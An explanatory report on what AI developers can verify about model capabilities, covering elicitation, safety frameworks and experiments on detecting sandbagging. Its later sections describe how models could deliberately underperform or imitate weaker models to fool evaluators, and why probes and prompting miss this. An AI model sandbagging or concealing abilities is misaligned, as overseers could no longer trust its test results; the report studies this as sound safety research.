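# What AI developers can and cannot reliably verify about their models' capabilities

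## What developers want to know about a model, and how they test for it

Capability evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run these tests before they release a new model and often while they are still training it. Some of the tests help sell the product. Regulators and safety researchers care most about tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks on its own. Developers publish much of what they find in a *system card*, a report released with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards.

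In this field, a model's *capability* is what it can do when it has good instructions and suitable tools and makes a real attempt. This is different from its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do. For example, a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one.

### Why developers have to test

Nobody can point to the line of code that gives a large language model a particular ability, the way a programmer can point to the line in a tax calculator that works out the tax. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, explains that these models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the model's simple processing units whenever the model makes a mistake. There are billions or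 trillions of these strengths, called *weights*, and the model's abilities are spread across them. The program code mostly specifies how to multiply the numbers together, and it would look much the same for a model that can find security flaws and for one that cannot.

The goal of the training is also a poor guide to what a model can do. A developer may train a model to predict the next word of a text and end up with one that can write software. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of models' inner workings, often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output, and Bengio and colleagues note that their methods need major simplifying assumptions. Developers therefore have to run experiments to find out what a model can do.

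*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that what these systems can do depends on context, prompting, the tools attached to them and the other software they work with. A model that fails to find a flaw by reading a program may succeed once it can run the program and see it crash. An *evaluation* therefore always tests a model in a particular setup, and the term covers the tasks, the tools, the scoring and the reasoning that leads from the score to a conclusion.

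### Four claims a developer may want to make

The easiest claim to support about a model is that it has some ability, such as finding a serious flaw in widely used software. One well-documented success is enough, and it sets a *lower bound* on what the model can do. A developer needs this claim to sell the model as a security tool, to justify the expense of stronger safeguards, or to warn software makers that models can find such flaws.

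To release the model without stronger safeguards, the developer needs to support the opposite claim, that the model cannot do X. This claim sets an *upper bound*, a level the model does not exceed with any prompt or tools. Failed attempts in a test are weak evidence for it. Developers also use upper-bound claims outside release decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's own models will not sabotage its work, starting from the claim that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

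Sometimes a developer can rely on a comparison instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of common practice, explains that if a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new one is safe enough too. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which makes scores comparable. Whether a model is better than the last one therefore determines how much new work a release needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publish a new risk analysis whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Comparison helps least with a company's most capable model, where the stakes are highest, because the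 company has no stronger model that it has already judged safe.

The remaining claim is a forecast that the model's successor will, or will not, do X. Companies need forecasts because protections against theft and misuse take time to build. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes one. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or *expects* AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, or 9× in all, so a doubled year would bring 9 × 9 = 81×.

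*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In its system card from the day before, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. Both can be true, because the filing made a forecast while the system card assessed a single model. But forecasts can be wrong because capabilities might change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk analysis.

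### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help attackers by finding flaws in software. Before anyone prompts the model, the developer writes a *threat model*, an account of who might do harm, by what steps, and with what help from the AI. Developers usually do this with specialists in the field. In this invented case, a criminal group with modest skills wants to break into hospital networks. It can buy tools that exploit known flaws, but hospitals repair those flaws. The group has no one who can discover flaws that nobody has reported yet. The Frontier Model Forum calls such a missing skill a bottleneck.

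The developer also needs a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 statement about a model then awaiting release, includes one. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover previously unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to attack them, with no human directing it step by step. A tester still has to decide how many systems are "many" and which count as well protected.

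The testers then choose the tasks. They cannot let the model attack real hospitals, so they need stand-ins. Quiz questions about computer security take little effort to run and a machine can mark them, but they don't show whether the model can find flaws itself. Old releases of real programs, with flaws that people have since found and repaired, are more realistic, although the model may have read about the repair in its training data. A replica of a hospital network that the model must enter from outside and take over is more realistic still, and the Frontier Model Forum would class it as a threat simulation. In the order the Forum outlines, developers first compare the new model with older ones, then test the bottleneck skill if the comparison is inconclusive, and simulate the whole attack if no bottleneck remains. The Forum adds that in practice developers often run these tests in parallel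 or go back and forth between them.

Suppose the testers choose 40 old programs, each with one serious flaw. They then have to get the model to show its full ability, which is called *elicitation*. They write and rewrite the instructions, give the model a machine to run the programs on, and build a *scaffold*, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools and manages the steps of a long task. They also have to distinguish inability from refusal, because a model that the developer has trained to turn down requests for attacks may score zero however skilled it is.

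A model's output varies from one run to the next, so testers run each task several times. More runs give the model more chances to succeed at least once. If it finds a given flaw in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one attempt and about 64% for 20. The 64% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can make 20 attempts and recognise a success.

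Testers score each run as a pass or a fail, and the rule for passing can be strict or lenient. They might accept a correct written description of the flaw, require an input that crashes the program, or require a working attack that gains control of the machine. The model might describe 25 of the 40 flaws, crash the program in 15 cases and gain control of the machine in 4. The developer could truthfully report any of these numbers in a system card.

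The testers then interpret the result in light of the threat model. Four takeovers in 40 attempts show that the model can do something the hospital attackers want, but not that it has reached the threshold. To judge that, the testers need to know how the old programs compare with well-protected current ones. They also need to read the records of the 36 failures, because some may have come from a clumsy scaffold and others from a real lack of skill. Two competent teams could interpret the same records differently.

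Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards, hold it back or order more tests. OpenAI (2025) had an internal Safety Advisory Group review the results for its o3 and o4-mini models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final judgment on the company's risk reports. Developers can act before they have a firm finding. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, some weeks before it concluded that the model had them.

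### Why safety policies came to depend on "cannot"

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic (2026), reviewing how the policy had worked, describes its core as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The three best-known frameworks differ in what they cover and in what happens when a model crosses a capability threshold.

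| Policy | Dangers covered | What a threshold means |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High" calls for security controls and safeguards; "Critical" halts further development until these meet a stricter standard |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | The model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm; early-warning tests have their own alert thresholds |
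| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | The company applies its own planned safeguards, and recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument for safety |

These documents change often. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was working on a new framework in August.

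An if-then rule requires extra safeguards only if a model reaches the threshold. A company can add safeguards without any evidence, but to go without them it has to show that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. This was easy when models were weak. A quick benchmark could show that a model did poorly on textbook biology and would therefore be little help to a weapon maker.

Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. Passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get a better answer, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

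Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies applied heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models had reached a capability threshold. This is sensible as long as the safeguards are not too burdensome. Anthropic found its own manageable, but doubts that this will hold at higher levels of capability. The thresholds also built less agreement about the risks than Anthropic had hoped. It had planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to urge other developers and governments to act. It reports some effect, but its uncertainty about whether its own models had crossed weakened its case.

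Version 3.4 goes further and no longer names the decisive tests beforehand. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely. For sabotage by misaligned models, that argument may at first rest mainly on what the models cannot do. As that becomes harder to maintain, the company expects to rely more on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about propensities. The new approach is more flexible, but outsiders can no longer check a published score against a published threshold. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

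### The evals gap

In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, called the underlying problem the *evals gap* ("evals" is short for "evaluations"). Company policies and laws such as the EU's AI Act had tied serious decisions to test results, but some of the tests those decisions required did not exist and others were immature. The usable ones covered so few of the routes to harm that they amounted to spot checks. Apollo expected the gap to widen unless the field put in much more effort, because more capable models can do more things that need testing, and long, multi-step tasks take far more work to build than quizzes.

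Apollo also believed that people, money and time could close the gap. Whether they can depends on what a decision-maker wants from a test. No amount of testing from the outside can guarantee that nobody will find a better way to draw out an ability. It looks much more feasible for people who track the errors in their past estimates to estimate how likely that is, and more tests would improve their estimates.

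Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" in a slightly different sense, to mean that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. They cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Test scores often seem to overstate how useful a model will be at work, but testers may also miss dangerous abilities in a model that can recognise a test or exploit a loophole in one. More tests would narrow the gap that Apollo described, but this one could remain. A developer could test for every danger on its list and still misjudge the threat to hospitals, because 40 old programs on a test machine do not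 closely resemble a hospital network.

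## Why a passed test proves more than a failed one

In the hospital example, the four takeovers showed that the model had some skill, but the 36 failures could have come from the model or from the testers' setup. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this asymmetry applies to capability testing in general. A success establishes a lower bound on the model's capability, but a failure doesn't establish an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of the model. Further training, a better scaffold or a new way of prompting might turn the failure into a success.

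Even a lower bound holds only for tasks like those in the test. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but the problems attackers need to solve don't come from it.

Because one genuine success is enough to show that a model has a capability, testers can put a lot of effort into a few runs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that people can step in when a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server stops the model, which would be impractical across hundreds of tasks. The paper calls the result an upper bound, meaning the best that AI agents can currently achieve. In this report's terms it is still a lower bound, because the next team may do better, but it is higher than the one testers would get without stepping in.

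### The assumptions behind "cannot"

A developer who concludes from a failed test that a model is harmless is reasoning as follows. If the model could do the dangerous thing, it would have succeeded at our tasks. It did not succeed, so it cannot do the dangerous thing. The logic is valid, but the first premise is hard to defend. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, break it down into three assumptions:

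1. The threat model is complete. If the testers considered only attacks on hospital software, their results don't cover a criminal who uses the model to trick staff into giving up passwords.
2. The test tasks stand in for the real ones. Success at the test task has to be *necessary* for the real attack. If the model can break in by a route that needs none of the tested skills, failing the test is no reassurance.
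3. The elicitation is adequate, meaning that the testers drew out as much ability as the threat requires.

*Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the model must remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this could fail if, for example, a model is partly competent at several components of an attack and picks up the missing ones from material it reads during the job.

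Developers often leave these assumptions unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability and lists the ways each step could fail. One is that a company under commercial pressure to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks at which the model does badly.

### How a new scaffold raised a score from 5% to 71%

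Barnett and Thiergart's main example of poor elicitation is from 2024 and concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. One class of task in Meta's security benchmark CyberSecEval 2 required the model to exploit a *buffer overflow*, a flaw that lets a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models still needed to improve a great deal.

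Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received a whole source file in its prompt and had to answer without room to reason. They built a scaffold called Naptime, which let the model browse the code, run short programs, watch the target in a debugger and have its answer checked automatically. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.71 with one attempt per task and 1.00 with ten. Barnett and Thiergart describe these scores as shares of vulnerabilities exploited, which is slightly inaccurate because the benchmark gives partial credit.

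Such gains can be uneven. Twenty attempts per task with the old prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 after 20 attempts with the new scaffold, and up to 0.72 once the prompt included a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. On a second class of task, involving more complex memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score rose from 0.16 to 0.36. However, it had already reached 0.32 with the old prompt after Glazunov and Brand installed a better crash detector.

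Many current tests supply tools like these, but they may stop the model too early. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this in 2026 by varying how many *tokens*, or chunks of text, a model could process during a task. One task is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In the technical paper behind this work, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed token budget can understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

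More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the security tasks it failed, but solved almost no more tasks when given a much larger budget. Testers therefore can't assume that a model which ran out of tokens was close to succeeding unless they test it with a larger budget.

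### What 50 failures rule out

Some failures are just bad luck, and testers can calculate how much bad luck could be hiding. Suppose a model makes *n* independent attempts at a task, with the same unknown chance *p* of success each time. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

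*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, and warns doctors not to conclude that the treatment is harmless. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, the upper limit on its true success rate is about 5.8%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would end without a success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit.

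| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts on average, a 50-attempt test will show no successes 95% of the time. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

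The limit applies only to the tasks in the test, and real systems such as hospital networks are not drawn at random from those tasks. A model that misunderstands a program will also tend to fail on it every time, so five attempts at each of ten programs are not equivalent to 50 independent samples of the world's software.

The upper limit also applies only to the elicitation that the testers used. In Glazunov and Brand's experiment, 20 attempts with the old prompt produced no full solution to any buffer overflow task. For a single task, the formula gives an upper limit of 14% on the chance of success per attempt after 20 failures. That may well be right for the old prompt, but with the new scaffold, ten attempts were enough for a perfect score.

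Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The rate they observe depends on the model, their procedure and their scoring rule. Kaur measures the value of a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, by how much more likely it is with an acceptable model than with a dangerous one. Suppose a dangerous model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts is then about 14 times as likely with the acceptable model, which is strong evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

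A better testing procedure can provide stronger evidence than a longer list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team succeeds against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failure is therefore nine times as likely with the acceptable model. If the team succeeded 90% of the time against both, a failure would be no evidence of which model it faced. So a failed test can be good evidence when the testers know how often their methods work. To find that out, they need models whose abilities they already know, which is one reason to run experiments with planted abilities.

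Scale is a further problem, because developers test models on hundreds or thousands of prompts and users then send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a partial solution. Its method calculates the probability that the model will give a harmful answer to each test prompt, rather than waiting for one to appear, and extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But forecasts for the single most effective prompt were too low about a third of the time. The method also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, so it can't account for an attacker with a better scaffold.

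### When testers can set an upper bound

For misuse by people, a developer only needs to show that no attacker will get more out of the model than its own testers did, which doesn't require knowing the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, though they think current tests fall short. Testers can have an advantage over attackers because they can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and train it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only the guarded version.

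*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, treats this as a comparison of labour and skill. It considers a hypothetical red team of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists it stands in for, and its members are probably more skilled. If the team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

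OpenAI tried something like this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model with *open weights*, which anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained away the model's refusals, then trained one copy to solve biology problems using a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles. The biology copy improved substantially, but on all but one of OpenAI's own tests it still scored below o3, a model OpenAI had already judged to be under its "High" threshold. The hacking copy hardly improved, and in simulated networks it scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did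 not reach High capability in either area, even after this training.

This is much better evidence than a failed benchmark because the testers tried hard to prove themselves wrong, but its strength still depends on what they tried. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets, simple scaffolds and a lack of real undiscovered flaws to train on among the reasons they may have missed some ability. They also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

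The comparison with attackers is weakest for open weights, because a developer can't recall the model and people can apply methods developed later. Redwood Research doubts that any red team can substitute for the whole machine learning research community. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve, and can restrict the model if the results get worse. That works only while the weights are secure, and Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed in 2024 that determined states could steal them. Goemans and colleagues point out that states may also hold material that the testers lack, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities. The argument is therefore much more convincing when the attackers are amateurs than when they are intelligence agencies.

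Goemans and colleagues address the remaining doubt with a *safety margin*. The developer sets its threshold low enough that a model just below it would still be safe if someone later found a better way to elicit its abilities. It is hard to know how large the margin should be. In OpenAI's hacking tests, none of the extra methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. AISI found a far larger effect from raising the token budget. With 2.5 million tokens, it estimated that the best models could complete, 80% of the time, security tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours, so a threefold margin would have been too small.

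A developer can measure how quickly scores rise with extra effort and set the margin accordingly. Even a flat curve may mislead, though. McFadyen and colleagues note that a cap on turns or time can make scores level off before the model reaches its real limit. A wide margin also means paying for safeguards on some models that don't need them. If models keep improving, they will use up any margin, which is why *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers to eventually stop relying mainly on arguments from inability.

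### When the danger is the model itself

If developers worry that a model might act against them on its own initiative, testers have to draw out its capabilities better than the model itself could, which is much harder than outdoing human attackers. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers would need to elicit something close to the model's true limit. The model might be able to use methods that no tester has thought of, or it might *sandbag* (deliberately underperform on the test).

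*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) treats the problem mathematically, describing a model and its evaluator by which inputs each can tell apart. If the evaluator can tell two inputs apart but the model can't, the model has to answer both in the same way, and a thorough evaluator will notice. But a model that can make every distinction the evaluator can, and more, can ignore the extra ones and answer as a weaker model would. Mahran proves that passing a test establishes a minimum level of ability but never a maximum, and that no test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating.

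The theorem shows that perfect concealment is possible, but not that any real model can manage it. It assumes that the model knows how its evaluator perceives things and can work out the right imitation. It also covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient.

Redwood Research is more hopeful that developers can overcome imperfect concealment. A model that sandbags on a few tasks will show a suspicious gap in its abilities, while one that sandbags on many gives ordinary training more chances to remove the habit. Further training on the dangerous task should also help, since "do not sandbag" is a simple lesson. This reasoning works best for skills that people can demonstrate or grade. If graders can't recognise a good answer, training can't reward it. Human demonstrations can also teach the wrong approach. On one set of research engineering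 tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so an agent trained to copy people might do worse than one using its own methods. Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", which seems right. However, the experiments would have to justify a much stronger claim for a model acting on its own than for misuse.

### Milder abilities as an early warning

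A model may become more capable between tests. Developers try to account for this by looking for *precursor* abilities, milder ones that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a model will probably learn to write basic programs before it can hide a back door in a complicated one. The developer continues training until the next test if the precursor is missing, and stops to prepare safeguards if it is present.

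This requires two things beyond good elicitation. The dangerous ability must depend on the precursor, and the gap between them must be wide enough for at least one test to fall inside it. Barnett and Thiergart describe how each can fail. If the gap is narrower than expected, both abilities may appear between one test and the next. A single underlying improvement may also produce both at once, and a better scaffold could do this without any new training. They conclude that developers can't yet rigorously justify either requirement. That seems too pessimistic for some pairs of skills, since a model can hardly take over a network without being able to move from one machine to another. But the criticism is fair when a model could reach the dangerous ability by several routes and testers have considered only one.

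A late warning matters less for misuse, because the developer can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. But a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal use, before anyone runs the final tests.

AISI's results show how the gap between a warning sign and a dangerous capability can close. The institute had estimated that the length of the security tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If a developer treats two-hour tasks as the warning sign and eight-hour tasks as dangerous, that rate gives it two doublings, or about nine months, to prepare. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came in far above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. The two models also succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so the tests couldn't show their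 upper limit. The estimates above were 2 hours on a small budget and 14 on a large one, so a test on the small budget would have found only the warning sign in models that could already do the dangerous tasks.

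## Experiments with abilities the testers planted themselves

To find out how often elicitation misses an ability, researchers measure a model's abilities, train the model to hide them, and see whether testers can recover them. The trained hiding stands in for sandbagging, and researchers call such a model a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology.

### Locking an ability behind a password

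*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that several later experiments also use. The researchers took a model that could do a task well and trained it on examples that showed good answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. After training, the model kept its full performance with the password but dropped to roughly the weaker model's level without it. They then tried to recover the full performance without using the password.

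The password shows that the ability is still there. Training a model to give bad answers could destroy the skill and leave testers nothing to find. The password also mustn't help with the task. Greenblatt and colleagues explain that asking a model to imitate a professional translator draws on French it already knows, while putting a French dictionary in the prompt supplies the French.

Their models were small, with around 7 billion weights, and the tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. The most successful method was *fine-tuning*, or further training on a limited set of examples, here correct solutions. On tasks with long answers, one solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a page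 of working.

Solutions to one category of problem usually unlocked the other categories too, even when each had its own password. Solutions from a subject that the researchers hadn't locked were much less effective. Testers may therefore need some idea of which abilities a model is hiding before they can recover them.

The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number. When the researchers used solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked model became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own full level, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a conclusion Anthropic had drawn about Claude 3, which it had tested for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

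When testers have no good solutions but can recognise one, they can use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for its better attempts. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code explanation. In mathematics, the locked model rarely produced correct solutions to reward, because it was imitating a very poor model.

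In 2025 Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game*. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they tried prompting, fine-tuning and *steering*, which means altering a model's internal signals while it runs. They tested password-locked models and models with *circuit breakers*, a kind of training that disrupts the internal signals behind unwanted answers. Fine-tuning on a few examples worked well on the password-locked models, but they concluded that steering failed. The 2026 paper partly contradicts that conclusion, because its own steering method recovers hidden multiple-choice reasoning about as well as fine-tuning does. The method is less successful with code, and it reaches its limit with the circuit-broken models.

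### A contest between builders and testers

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were hiding something, but people who test a real model don't know whether it is, and they may wrongly suspect an honest one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, run by AISI with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, that was designed to include this uncertainty. A red team of three or four people built five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were hiding an ability, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. For comparison, the blue team had a weaker model that it knew was honest.

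Two of the five models were password-locked. The other three were honest, but two of them had harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team was not allowed to train the models for the first 160 person-hours of its work, but could for the last 80. To win, it had to assign a probability of hiding abilities of at least 90% to each locked model and at most 50% to each honest one, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

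| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, no training allowed | Estimate with training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In its first report, the team expressed confidence that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It was most suspicious of Yew, which was a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. Taylor and colleagues think that the team probably exaggerated its estimates because of the 90% rule, but that it would have done badly anyway.

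### Where the false alarms came from

The blue team began by reading the models' answers, with help from AI tools. This had worked in an easier practice round, where one model made mistakes that looked deliberate. But Cedar gave the kind of wrong answers a weaker model gives, and the team found nothing suspicious in them. Mahran's theorem is about exact imitation, but Cedar's imitation escaped detection without being exact. The AI tools also wrongly flagged honest models. One tool flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspicious because it was so close to half.

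Prompting was even less reliable. The team tried worked examples and sixteen sets of instructions, looking for prompts that produced a surprising jump in a model's score. Honest models' scores jumped too, sometimes after a prompt unrelated to the task. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. The one correct result was a rise of 8 percentage points for Oak on the hacking puzzles, but the team had no principled way to tell it from the false alarms.

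The team used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, and trained them to distinguish a model playing an honest character from the same model playing a dishonest one. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many of the tests, which was the best evidence anyone found in the first phase. However, they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and they didn't work on Oak. Maple looked suspicious only because the team had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations. The team couldn't confirm what the probes were detecting and hardly used them in its verdicts. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) supports this caution, citing evidence that probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly from one type of deception to another.

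Fine-tuning on a single correct solution was the most useful method. It raised Cedar's scores sharply, especially on the tests where Cedar had been hiding the most ability. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking puzzles. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

A large gain from training still doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the improvement from training was not hidden ability. Baobab, which was honest, gained 10 points on the science questions. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

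Recovering an ability is therefore easier than proving that a model had hidden it, and recovery is usually enough for a capability test. The developer wants to know whether the model can break into the hospital network, and it makes little difference whether a low score came from sandbagging or a poor prompt. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test tasks. Developers still need to detect sandbagging to decide whether they can trust a model in other work.

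Other kinds of training were less dependable. Training on a single science solution raised Cedar's score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but training on solutions from other tasks didn't raise the score of Oak, which hid its ability only on those puzzles. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't improve any of their scores, although it had recovered hidden abilities in Hofstätter and colleagues' experiments.

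Results from adding random noise also vary. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* reports that small random changes to the weights often improve a sandbagging model and make an honest one worse, and calls this a reliable signal. Taylor and colleagues found a much weaker effect. At the most favourable noise level, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where their models were hiding an ability and 4% on tasks where they weren't. When a model underperformed because it was instructed to, noise typically doubled its score. A method that detects one kind of planted sandbagging may therefore work poorly on another.

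These experiments are the closest thing to a direct measurement of how often elicitation fails, but they are too small to give a rate. In the final game, one correct solution was enough to recover the full ability of both locked models. A method that misses hidden abilities 78% of the time would still succeed twice in a row about one time in 20, so by the usual 95% standard two successes can't rule out a miss rate that high. The contest is also hard to repeat. *AuditBench* (2026) points out that such games need available human auditors and can't be rerun once the players know the answers, and instead provides a varied set of models with hidden behaviours on which researchers can compare auditing tools.

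### Recovery with weaker teachers

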